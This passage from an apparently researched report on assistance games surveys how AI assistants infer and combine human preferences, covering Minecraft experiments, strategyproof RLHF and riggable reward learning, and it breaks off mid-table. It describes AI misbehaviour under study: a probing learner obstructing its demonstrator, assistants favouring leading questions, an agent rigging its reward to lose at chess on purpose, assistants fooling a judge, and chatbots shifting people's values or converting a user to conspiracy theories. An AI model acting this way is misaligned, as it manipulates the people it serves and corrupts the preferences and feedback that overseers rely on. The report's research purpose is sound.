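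The table shows the best imitation and piKL models, which learned from all 18 games. Prediction error measures how badly a model predicted the actions of people playing alone.

| Simulated human | Prediction error | House built after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
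| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The efficient builders were much faster than people but predicted human actions poorly. The imitators predicted single actions best, but their small errors accumulated and they fell behind. The piKL models came close to people on both measures.

The researchers then trained an assistant with each of the eight simulated humans and tested it with all of them. Assistants trained with piKL models did best overall, and those trained with the efficient builders did worst. An assistant that has only worked with near-perfect builders has had no practice with someone who hesitates or misplaces a block.

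The AssistanceZero assistant, paired with the best piKL model, built 26% of the house and reduced its partner's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that learned to imitate an expert helper built 3% and saved its partner about four actions, even after a search over 540 training settings. This imitation corresponds to the first stage of training for many language-model assistants. The comparison did not include RLHF, which would have required people to judge single moves in the game.

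Sixteen people then completed a practice round and built a house under four conditions, in varying order. They rated each assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

| Assistant | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Imitation of an expert | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Human expert | 4.0 |

Participants needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and they were impressed by how it learned from corrections. They could see the design on screen as a transparent blueprint, so they did not have to decide what they wanted. Someone designing a house as she goes might break a block because she has changed her mind, and the assistant could mistake this for a correction.

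### Probing a partner by acting

An assistant can also act specifically to see how its partner reacts. *Interactive Agent Modeling by Learning to Probe* (Shu, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) trained a learner to do this with a simulated demonstrator. In one task, the demonstrator crosses a room through a gap in a wall. If the gap never moves, a passive learner sees only one path and may conclude that the demonstrator always walks that way. A learner that removes another block from the wall can see the demonstrator switch to the new gap, which suggests that the demonstrator wants the shortest route across.

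The learner summarises the demonstrator's behaviour up to time t in a list of numbers, mₜ, and earns a reward of

‖mₜ − mₜ₋₁‖²

The learner therefore gains whenever the demonstrator does something that changes the learner's summary. It also learns to predict the demonstrator's actions. Kleine Büning and colleagues proved a related theorem, that an assistant's policy can expose a partner's reward function, but here the learner has to discover useful changes by experiment.

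Shu and colleagues tested what the learners had learned by having them do the demonstrator's task in new settings, using their model of the demonstrator. The table shows how often they succeeded.

| How the learner gained experience | Crossing the wall | Maze | Joining blocks | Sorting numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watched | 11% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Interfered at random | 13% | 0% | 23% | 80% |
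| Learned to probe | 71% | 36% | 43% | 82% |

Probing helped most when only a few well-chosen changes were informative. In the sorting task, changing numbers at random worked almost as well. In a separate test of cooperation, a learner that had built its model by probing also became a better helper than one that had only watched. The model built by probing also helped when the researchers rewarded the learner for hindering the demonstrator.

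The learner's probing also began to obstruct the demonstrator. In the maze, the learner placed doors so that the demonstrator had to go back and forth for tools, and it eventually learned to block the way just before the last door. Its reward counted only changes in behaviour, so it lost no reward when the demonstrator failed to finish in time.

In an assistance game, the assistant shares the person's reward, so getting in the person's way lowers its own reward too. Delaying dinner from the second round to the third reduces the reward by 0.09 at γ = 0.9, so the assistant should do so only if what it learns is worth more than that. A separate bonus for information can lead it to give up more reward than the information is worth. Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, in *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks* (2023), studied robots that learn how a partner wants to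 divide the work. Someone unloading a dishwasher may want to handle the glasses herself, for example, but be happy to leave the cutlery to the robot. In simulations of a six-round tidying task, one version of the robot received a bonus for creating situations in which the partner's next choice could be informative. The bonus reduced the reward in the first round or two and at best increased it marginally in later rounds.

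### Assistance games with language models

Laidlaw and colleagues outlined how to train a language-model assistant in an assistance game. The messages would be the actions, the conversation so far would be the state, and a written description of a task would replace θ. One language model would be given the description and play the user. Another would use the description to judge, at the end, whether the assistant had completed the task. In a programming version, the goal would be a set of tests, some of them hidden from the user, so the assistant would earn reward by fixing a bug that the user had not noticed.

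In 2026, M R and colleagues trained an assistant to ask questions about photographs. That assistant has most of these parts, but its simulated user only answered questions and never worked on the description or corrected a draft. The assistant therefore could not learn from joint work as the Minecraft assistant did.

Two difficulties remain in extending this approach from building houses to holding conversations. AssistanceZero can average over designs because a house is a fixed grid of blocks, but a written task has no comparable list of parts. The judge can also make mistakes, so an assistant that gains nothing by fooling the user may still gain by fooling the judge. Laidlaw and colleagues expect less of this deception than in RLHF, because the judge would know the task and be as capable as the assistant.

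### Choices for a designer

A designer has to decide what kind of partner the assistant should expect. In the tidying simulations of Zhao and colleagues, some partners assumed that the robot would respond in the best possible way, while others acted to teach it. Robots did best with the kind of partner they expected. Zhao and colleagues' method beat the alternatives with some partners but not with others, so a method that does well on average with one kind of simulated human may still fail with another.

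The principal may also still be learning what she likes. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied a person who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards, such as brands of coffee, and learns from each try. If she buys the same brand twice because she has not tried the others, a robot that assumes she knows her tastes will overestimate how much she likes it. In their experiments, a robot that ignored her learning could be worse than no help. *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, a later retrospective, criticised the study's simulated people as unrealistic. More broadly, the assistant in *More Than Irrational* (2025) infers a person's cognitive limits while helping her. It has to track both those limits and her current beliefs, which makes planning much harder.

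Training with varied partners protects against some of these errors, but only if the variation includes the habits of real users. A hundred principals that all signal by moving first would not prepare an assistant for someone who waits. The designer can keep some kinds of partner out of training and then test the assistant with them, as well as with people.

How boldly the assistant should act depends on whether its mistakes are reversible. In the Minecraft game, placing a wrong block loses 1 point and removing it earns 1 point, so an error that someone corrects wastes little except time and effort. An assistant that learns there has good reason to try things and wait for corrections. In the kitchen, a second slice of bread permanently ruins the soup. A designer who moves an assistant from the Minecraft game to the kitchen has to change the penalties in training, or the assistant will be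 too bold.

If a designer does not trust an assistant to infer a person's goals, the assistant can instead give her more options. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) adds a reward for the person's *empowerment*, a measure of how much control she has over what happens next. In the paper's example, a robot wrongly infers that someone wants to go through door B and opens only that one. A robot that increases her empowerment opens B and C. It leaves A shut because she could not fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C. This robot does not need to guess where she wants to go, but its reward also counts options she will never use.

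With a reasonable prior over goals, the assistant can calculate when to hold back. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) considers an assistant that learns the true reward function at a known time t and can learn nothing about it before then. Until that time, its best policy maximises

E[Σ γⁱ R(sᵢ; θ)] + γᵗ E[V*(sₜ; θ)]

The sum covers the steps before t, and V* is the value of acting optimally once θ is known. The second term rewards the assistant for leaving the world in a state from which it can still achieve many different goals.

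Suppose the principal is out, and the assistant has one unit of bread and one of meat ready after two rounds. She will say which dish she wants when she returns after the third. Adding bread now would complete a sandwich worth 0.81, but there is a 50% chance she wants one, so the expected reward is 0.405. If the assistant waits, it can finish a sandwich in the fourth round (0.729) or soup in the fifth (0.656), for an average of 0.69. Making the sandwich early is better only if she is more than 89% likely to want one. But if she returns after the tenth round instead, waiting is worth only 0.33, so the assistant should make the sandwich now even if she is 50% likely to want it.

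## Learning from and with more than two agents

So far, this report has considered one assistant serving one principal. With more agents, the reward functions to be recovered depend on who takes part. In a household, for example, several people may want different dinners, and several assistants may each know something about the same person.

| Who takes part | The target | What the evidence can reveal |
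|---|---|---|
| Several principals who want the same thing | Their shared reward function | What one principal's behaviour could reveal, with less random error |
| Several principals who want different things | Each person's reward function, and a rule for combining them | Each reward function, if people are truthful, but not the rule |
| Several assistants that each know part of what one principal wants | Her reward function | Whatever their combined observations support |

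### Principals who want the same thing

If several principals share a reward function, the assistant can treat them as one principal who has supplied more data. Suppose two people want the same dish, cook in separate kitchens, and both start with bread. If one person starting with bread makes the odds of a sandwich 3 to 2, two people doing so make the odds 9 to 4, and the probability of a sandwich rises from 60% to 69%.

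An agent can learn from several people even if their tastes differ a little. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) cites a proof that a common IRL method finds a good policy when each person's reward function is a random variation on the same underlying one. Random variations average out, but a shared mistake doesn't, so if no cook has noticed the tomatoes, learning from a hundred cooks will mislead the assistant more than learning from one.

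### Why people with different preferences may misreport them

If one person wants soup and another wants a sandwich, a reward function inferred from their pooled behaviour will match neither person's preferences. The robot has to estimate each person's reward function and then combine them with a *social welfare function*, such as the sum. Fickinger and colleagues call this a *multi-principal assistance game*. The robot maximises the combined reward, but each person maximises only her own, so she may gain by misleading the robot.

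Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla share a pot of soup. They want 4, 5 and 9 grams of salt in it, and each person's loss is the square of the distance from their ideal. The total loss is smallest at the average, 6 grams, where it is 4 + 1 + 9 = 14. If the robot adds the average of the amounts they report, Carla can get her 9 grams by claiming to want 18. Her loss then falls from 9 to 0, while the total rises from 14 to 41.

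Carla can find the best lie by calculating 3 × 9 − 4 − 5 = 18. Fickinger and colleagues showed that a similar calculation works against a widely used form of IRL, which looks for a reward function whose policy matches the average features of everyone's demonstrations. Person i's best lie is the demonstration whose features come closest to

N · φ* − Σ φ(τⱼ)

where N is the number of people, φ* is the features she wants the robot's behaviour to have, and the sum covers the other people's demonstrations. A computer can find this demonstration quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation does not protect the robot. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in an earlier version of the paper, simulated a demonstrator who did best by being honest when the other person had similar tastes, but not when their tastes conflicted.

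RLHF has the same weakness. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved that one strategic rater can make the policy from an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, a rater who disagrees with all the others gets her way by exaggerating her interest in a feature that nobody actually cares about. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), one incentive to lie arises because RLHF implicitly combines ratings in a way that resembles a Borda count. In a Borda count, an option earns points for every alternative that a voter ranks below it, so a voter can help her favourite by ranking its strongest rival last.

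### Gibbard's theorem

A group decision procedure is *straightforward* if everyone has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. In 1978, the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that if people's preferences can take any form, every straightforward procedure is a random mixture of two unattractive types: those with only two possible outcomes and those in which one person alone controls the result.

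Choosing a person at random and doing what she wants is simple and treats everyone equally. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that RLHF with anonymous raters can become this kind of random dictatorship under certain conditions. But following one person can be very bad for everyone else. Kleine Buening and colleagues used a related theorem to show that any fully strategyproof method, where nobody gains by lying, achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total reward in the worst case, where k is the number of raters. With five raters, this limit is 20%, and more data does not raise it.

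### Work that is costly to fake

Gibbard's theorem applies to learning from demonstrations because each demonstration acts as a vote. It assumes that a vote matters to the voter only through its effect on the outcome. Fickinger and colleagues observed that real work also has direct consequences for the person who does it. She therefore chooses her demonstration τᵢ to maximise

w · Rᵢ(τᵢ) + E[Rᵢ(τ_R)]

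where τ_R is what the robot does afterwards and w is how much her own work matters to her relative to the robot's.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla vote on dinner, and the robot breaks ties at random. Carla values a sandwich at 0.5, soup at 0.4 and salad at 0.1. Ana votes for soup and Ben for salad. If Carla votes honestly for the sandwich, the three-way tie gives her an average of 0.33. If she votes for soup, soup wins and she gets 0.4, so she does better by lying.

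Now suppose people vote by making and eating a dish at lunch, and Carla cares about lunch as much as dinner (w = 1). An honest vote is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 to her and a dishonest one 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so she does better by voting honestly. For three voters and three options, Fickinger and colleagues calculated that a third of all possible reward functions give a voter a reason to lie in some situation if she only has to announce her vote. If she has to make and eat the dish she votes for, as Carla does, the share falls to a ninth.

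They proved that honesty is always best if rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M and w is greater than M. When each person makes a single choice, a dishonest choice lowers her payoff by at least w, because it is at least one unit worse than her best option, and the robot's response can raise her payoff by at most M. The result does not contradict Gibbard's theorem, because it limits the preferences people can have by ruling out indifference to one's own vote.

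The condition is demanding. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to 10, people's own work has to matter over ten times as much to them as the robot's. If rewards need not be whole numbers, w has to exceed M divided by the smallest gap between anyone's best and next-best options, which may be tiny. In the paperclips and staples game, the principal makes two items and the robot then makes 90, so a principal who gave a false demonstration would lose very little compared with what they could gain. Having people demonstrate through their own work therefore protects least against false demonstrations when the robot does most of the work.

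Fickinger and colleagues give Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a real example of learning from inputs that people can fake without consequences. In 2016, pranksters on Twitter took less than 24 hours to train it to make racist comments. The researchers argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences for the sender.

Even honest demonstrations may not reveal enough. Suppose one person values three dishes at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle dish has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would choose to make it. Fickinger and colleagues therefore designed a robot that lets people take turns choosing, and carries out a choice only if that person has not made it before. People would rather have good things sooner, so they choose in order of preference. The robot gives a dish 1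 point for each first place, ½ for each second place and ⅓ for each third. Half the time it picks a dish uniformly at random, and otherwise it picks one with probability proportional to its points. Here it would serve the middle dish about 30% of the time. In the worst case, the best possible total exceeds the robot's expected total by a factor that grows no faster than √(M log M), where M is now the number of actions.

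### Payments and medians

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism also discourages lying, by charging each person for the effect of their report on everyone else. Without Carla, Ana and Ben would choose 4.5 grams of salt and lose 0.5 between them. If Carla reports honestly, they get 6 grams and lose 5, so she pays the difference, 4.5. If she claims to want 18 grams, Ana and Ben lose 41 and she pays 40.5. The lie reduces her own loss by 9 but raises her payment by 36.

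Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, adapted VCG payments to groups, such as the departments of a company, that share the cost of training one language model. They proved that when training maximises the sum of rewards without payments, a group can usually gain by misreporting. The payments make honest reporting each group's best strategy, whatever the others report.

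The table compares the average, with and without payments, to two rules that need no money.

| Rule | Salt if everyone is honest | Total loss | Can Carla gain by exaggerating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 6 g | 14 | Yes, she can get 9 g |
| Average with VCG payments | 6 g | 14, plus payments | No |
| Median | 5 g | 17 | No |
| A randomly chosen person's ideal | 4, 5 or 9 g | 28 on average | No |

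The median stays at 5 grams whether Carla asks for 9 or 18. Gibbard's theorem doesn't apply here because the options lie on a line and everyone prefers amounts closer to their ideal. Kleine Buening and colleagues extended the idea to reward functions with several features. Their method estimates each person's reward parameters from their comparisons, takes the median of each one across people, and chooses a policy that does well even if the estimates are somewhat wrong. The most anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per person. This guarantee requires that the assistant can adjust every feature independently, for example by changing the salt without changing the spice.

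With VCG payments, the group still gets the outcome with the highest total reward, but the method assumes that people can measure their rewards in money. A fee that deters someone on a low income may mean little to someone rich, so the robot could mistake wealth for strength of preference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also describes *peer prediction*, which pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's. It can reward honest answers when nobody can check them directly, but the payment would have to outweigh what someone could gain by swaying the result. VCG also becomes harder to apply when the group makes a long series of decisions. An informal note, *Mechanism design for goal-seeking agents*, discusses whether agents could bid honestly on every action but does not settle the question.

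### The value judgement in a sum

Even if everyone is honest, someone has to decide how to combine their rewards. Suppose Ana and Ben have the following rewards for two dishes.

| Dish | Ana | Ben | Sum | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Soup | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

A robot that maximises the sum of Ana's and Ben's rewards makes the sandwich, because Ana gains more from it than Ben loses. A robot that maximises the reward of whoever is worse off makes soup.

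The sum also depends on how the robot compares one person's units with another's. The earlier version of the paper by Fickinger and colleagues assumes that each person's rewards add up to 1. With this scaling, the sandwich totals 0.83 and soup totals 1.17, so maximising the sum now favours soup. The robot cannot learn which scale is right by observing Ana and Ben separately, because multiplying all of one person's rewards by a positive number does not change that person's behaviour.

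Choosing whom to include also takes judgement. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the raters represent everyone the system should serve, while Sun and colleagues weight groups by size. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) raises a different concern, that picking one winning answer discards information when people would accept several. If Ana and Ben slightly prefer different dishes but would be happy with either, picking a winner makes their preferences look like a conflict that the robot has to resolve.

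### Shared meanings and different priorities

A system that can treat people differently does not always have to combine their preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes methods that sort raters into groups and learn a reward function for each group, and others that learn a separate one for each user.

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, combine grouping with the separation of concepts from priorities. They assume that members of a society largely agree on what each value means but weigh the values differently. One of their simulations has firefighters who care about professionalism, meaning following best practice, and proximity, meaning saving lives at all costs. A shared list of reward functions **R** scores every action on each value,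 and group l has a list of weights W_l that add up to 1:

R_l(s, a) = W_l · **R**(s, a)

Suppose an action scores 0.8 on professionalism and −0.2 on proximity. A group with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 values it at 0.55, while a group with the opposite weights values it at 0.05.

The algorithm learns the meanings, the groups and a policy for each group together:

1. Fit the shared reward functions and an initial set of groups to existing comparisons.
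2. Act in the environment with the policy for one group's weights, and record what happens.
3. From time to time, show pairs of recorded trajectories to a random selection of people. Ask which trajectory is better on each value, and which they prefer overall.
4. Move each person to the group whose weights best predict her overall preferences.
5. Adjust the shared reward functions and the weights to fit the answers better.
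6. Improve the policies, and return to the second step.

Answers to questions about a single value, such as which trajectory is more professional, help define that value. Overall preferences show how much it matters. The designer sets only the maximum number of groups.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated firefighters and on a car that balances reaching its destination with safety and comfort. They compared it with an earlier method that learns several reward functions but does not adapt its groups during learning.

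| | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | 15 | 28 |
| Different sets of priorities among them | 5 | 14 |
| Groups the new algorithm found | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Overall preferences predicted, new algorithm | 96.8% | 90.8% |
| Overall preferences predicted, earlier method | 92.2% | 89.0% |
| Judgements about single values predicted, new algorithm | 95–97% | 75–89% |
| Judgements about single values predicted, earlier method | 86–92% | 65–88% |

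The algorithm recovered reward functions for groups, not for each person, and in the car simulation it merged many different sets of priorities. The simulated people were also designed to agree on what terms like "safety" mean, so the test did not cover societies where people disagree about this. When only one policy can run, as with a shared pot of soup, someone still has to choose between the groups.

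Grouping also assumes that people have preferences to learn. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters sometimes disagree because they have no settled view. The algorithm would still assign to a group someone who answered at random. Asking the same question twice would help reveal such cases.

### Assistants that pool what they know

When several assistants serve one principal, they are again trying to learn a single reward function. Suppose one assistant saw the principal start with bread, which puts the odds that she wants a sandwich at 3 to 2. Another found a shopping list that is twice as likely if she wants a sandwich as if she doesn't. If the two clues are independent given what she wants, together they raise the odds to 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%.

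If both assistants instead saw the same slice of bread, multiplying their odds gives 9 to 4, or 69%, but the right answer is still 60%. They can avoid counting the same evidence twice by exchanging observations rather than conclusions.

### Training language models to work together

Three recent projects trained language models to share information or settle disagreements. None of them recovered a person's reward function.

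In *Don't lie to your friends*, Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025) trained a model through *collaborative self-play*. One copy of the model received a factual question and passed it to two other copies, one of which could search Wikipedia and the other medical abstracts. Each of these helpers decided whether to search, and whether to give its answer confidently or mark it as uncertain. The whole group received a reward for how closely the final answer matched a known correct answer, minus a small penalty for each search.

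The first copy could not see which helper had sent which answer, so it had to rely on the confidence stated in each answer. This gave the helpers a reason to mark weak answers as uncertain. When the researchers revealed which helper was which, the model became worse at distinguishing answers it knew from guesses.

The researchers then tested the trained model on its own. With access to Wikipedia, it searched on 18% of biomedical questions, down from 97% before training, and its score on them rose from 0.42 to 0.54 out of 1. On questions about obscure topics from a dataset it had not trained on, it searched too little, and its score fell from 0.52 to 0.43. The copies all had the same knowledge, but their different search tools gave them useful information to pool.

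*Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2025) studies models that have to judge a partner's suggestions. In one puzzle, four cards show U, S, 8 and 9, and the group has to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right cards to turn over are U and 9. A partner might suggest turning over the 8, which sounds sensible but cannot disprove the rule.

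Their training rewarded progress towards the correct solution. In the version without free conversation, for example, a model gained 1 point for supporting a correct card and lost 1 for supporting a wrong one. The model also received a penalty if its response would have been very different had it been warned that its partner's suggestion could not help. On the card puzzle with full conversation, the trained model's accuracy was 0.88, compared with 0.82 for the best alternative. Too strong a penalty made the model more consistent but worse at solving the task.

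The groups also agreed more, although the training had not rewarded agreement. In preliminary tests, Nath and Krishnaswamy found that rewarding consensus directly often made the answers less correct. The models had learned to solve puzzles with known answers, and their partner was always GPT-4o, so the study did not test whether the models could learn what a person wants.

Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, rewarded agreement. Two copies of a model received a moral dilemma and opposing roles, such as protecting a patient's confidentiality and seeking justice for someone wrongly imprisoned. They had up to seven rounds to agree on a plan. A language model judged whether they had agreed, and it also scored the plan from 0 to 5 for "Collective Agency", an objective that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. If they did not agree, the reward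 was 0.

Training raised the share of negotiations that ended in agreement from about 91% to 97% and lowered the average number of rounds from 2.3 to 1.9. Another language model, acting as judge, found that the trained model resolved conflicts better than the original in 57% to 63% of the comparisons where the judge's verdict was consistent. But a language model had written the dilemmas and roles, and the researchers had chosen the objective, so the negotiators had no person's values to discover.

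Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may mean premature compromise. Under their scoring, agreeing on a weak plan worth 2 scores higher than a careful discussion that ends without agreement. An unresolved disagreement can be useful to assistants trying to serve a principal, because it may show them what to ask her.

### When agreement is evidence

Suppose a principal wants one of two dishes, five assistants each identify the right one 80% of the time, and all five say soup. If the dishes were equally likely beforehand and the assistants' errors are independent, the odds in favour of soup are (0.8 / 0.2)⁵, or 1,024 to 1. If the assistants are copies that saw the same evidence and always give the same answer, the probability of soup is 80%, the same as if only one had answered.

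Most groups fall between these extremes. Suppose half the time all five copy a single judgement, and the other half they judge independently. The probability that all five are right is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8⁵ = 0.564, and that all five are wrong is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2⁵ = 0.100. Their agreement therefore raises the probability of soup only from 80% to 85%.

Adding more assistants does not solve this problem. If n assistants make equally accurate numerical estimates, such as how much she minds salt, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

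n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent assistants. With ρ = 0.5, five assistants are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two.

Assistants that overestimate how independent their opinions are can overrule the person they serve. Suppose they ask the principal what she wants, and she says a sandwich. Her answer is right 90% of the time. Assistants that correctly allow for their shared judgements lower the probability of soup from 85% to 38% and make the sandwich. Assistants that treat their five opinions as independent still put soup at 99%, so they ignore her answer.

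Her answer is such strong evidence because it does not share the assistants' errors. Assistants can also get more independent evidence by observing her on different occasions, or by using different assumptions about how she makes choices. They should record their conclusions before seeing each other's, since an assistant that has read the others' answers may just repeat them.

However, assistants that differ more can also be harder to teach. In *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, Lopes and Melo (2019) studied a teacher whose learners infer reward functions in different ways, and found that one demonstration may no longer be enough to teach them all as their differences grow. A principal with varied assistants may have to give some of them separate demonstrations.

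## When the inquiry changes the values it is meant to find

In an assistance game, the reward parameter θ never changes, so the assistant's questions can only reveal it. Real people's preferences are less fixed. The wording of a question can influence the answer, and a bad bowl of soup can put someone off soup for years. If one answer would let the assistant do more for the principal than another, it may have a reason to steer her toward that answer.

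Suppose the principal is equally likely to want a sandwich or soup, and the assistant is better at making sandwiches. Her reward is 2 if she wants a sandwich and gets one, 1 if she wants soup and gets it, and 0 if she gets the wrong dish. If the assistant asks a neutral question and she answers truthfully, the expected reward is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5.

Now suppose the assistant asks, "You'd like a sandwich, wouldn't you?" and she says yes 90% of the time. An assistant that scores itself by her answer expects 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9, so it prefers the leading question. But if the extra yeses are only politeness, she says yes every time she wants a sandwich and 80% of the time she wants soup, and in those soup cases she gets the wrong dish. Her true expected reward is then only 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.1.

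### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied agents that learn a reward function and pursue it at the same time. They call a learning process *unriggable* if the reward function that the agent expects to learn, averaged over everything it might observe, is the same whatever the agent does. Otherwise the process is *riggable*. In the kitchen, the averages are

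neutral question: 0.5 R(sandwich) + 0.5 R(soup)

leading question: 0.9 R(sandwich) + 0.1 R(soup)

The two averages differ, so an assistant that treats every answer as true has a riggable learning process. It can meet the condition by discounting answers to leading questions. By Bayes' rule, a yes should raise the probability of a sandwich only to 0.5 / 0.9, or 56%, and a no should lower it to zero. The average after the leading question is then 0.9 × 0.56 = 0.5, the same as for the neutral question. The assistant now correctly values the leading question at 1.1 and asks the neutral one instead.

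A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change. This condition is stronger, and Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child choosing between banking, the easier goal, and medicine. The child asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final.

| What the child knows about the parents | Learning process | Reason |
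|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Both parents would report the same fact |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | Neither parent favours banking on average, but if they disagree, the choice of parent decides the career |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable | The child picks the career by picking the parent |

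An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another example, an agent is rewarded for winning at chess, and a coin toss decides whether it plays white or black. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded for losing. The process is unriggable because white's victory is the goal half the time with or without the reversal. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the reward.

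Armstrong and colleagues put the career example into a small grid, where reaching some money was worth 10 to a banker, reaching a stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and every step subtracted 0.1. The father stood nearer to the agent than the mother did. One agent treated the first answer it heard as final. The other pursued whatever career the mother would have named if the agent had gone straight to her, which the researchers treated as the correct goal.

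| What the parents would say | What the first agent did | Its true reward | Reward of the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asked the mother, though her answer was certain | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Avoided asking and took the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer, independently | Asked the father, who was nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Either answer, always in agreement | Asked the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

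In the second row, the agent could predict that either parent would say doctor. But its rule gave banking a weight of one half until it asked, so the money still counted for 5, and asking would have removed that reward.

The second agent uses a *counterfactual* rule, which makes any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues compare it to telling an agent to pursue the goal that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can't change what the envelope would have contained by writing its own message. In the kitchen, the assistant would serve whatever the principal would have chosen if asked neutrally. The assistant must be able to estimate that choice, and the designer must define "neutrally". Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

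An assistance game satisfies the stronger condition by construction, because θ is fixed before play and the assistant only updates its belief about it. This guarantee no longer applies if talking to the assistant changes what the principal wants.

### Evidence from conversations with language models

Recent experiments have found such changes, although the chatbots in them were not used to learn anyone's values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements and four with a control chatbot. The persuasive chatbot made judgements stricter or more lenient, as instructed. The effects were mostly large (Cohen's d from 0.74 to 1.58, where 0.8 is conventionally large) and had grown two weeks later (1.04 to 2.07). The control conversations did not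 change participants' judgements. Participants did not notice the persuasion, and they found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing.

A chatbot may not need such instructions to have an effect. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) measured 200 people's value priorities with a standard questionnaire before and after conversations about dilemmas, and found that talking to language models temporarily shifted those priorities towards personal concerns. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two preregistered studies with 1,604 participants in total. Some of them discussed a real conflict from their own lives, either with a model that tended to endorse what they had done or with one that did not. Those who received the endorsements were less willing to repair the relationship. If an assistant endorsed a person's actions in this way and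 then asked what they wanted, the answer would partly reflect the assistant's own influence.

Some of these shifts may be improvements. *DeliberationBench* (2026) measured how conversations with six language models affected the opinions of 4,088 Americans, and compared the effects with those of deliberative polls, in which people discuss balanced information before giving their opinions again. The conversations changed beliefs on many topics, and the changes were associated with those in the polls. The six models' effects did not differ significantly on any of the 12 topics, although participants rated the conversations quite differently. Together with the equal ratings for the persuasive and control chatbots, this suggests that a designer cannot detect influence by asking users whether they liked the conversation.

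Short preference interviews may be safer than these conversations. Li and colleagues found no sign that their interviews changed people's judgements, but GPT-4, which asked the questions, had no objective that favoured particular answers.

### Whose values count when they change

Suppose Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order a burger. She may be sincere both times. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use this example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* to show that even perfect knowledge of a person's preferences would not settle what the assistant should do.

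In their model, an action can change both the state of the world and the person's reward parameter:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Here θ covers everything that affects her judgement, including beliefs and emotions. The designer must decide which θ to use when scoring each step, and this choice determines what kinds of influence the assistant will seek.

In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates seeing them at −100. After one exposure, he believes them and rates further exposure at +100, but he returns to his original state if the AI stops showing them.

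If the AI scores each exposure by Bob's values *at the time*, the first exposure loses 100 and each later one gains 100. Three exposures total +100, so the AI should convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective.

If Bob's *later* values count, converting him earns reward from the first step, because the converted Bob approves of his conversion. RLHF can resemble this, since raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

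Using Bob's *earlier* values protects him if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he already believes them when the AI learns his reward function, the AI will keep him a believer, and will convert him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Serving earlier values can also leave someone unhappy for a long time. Derek, a character they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his original ambition will push him to become a poet and then keep him at it, even though he would by then rate every step at −10.

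They also considered five less direct rules.

| Rule | Cost |
|---|---|
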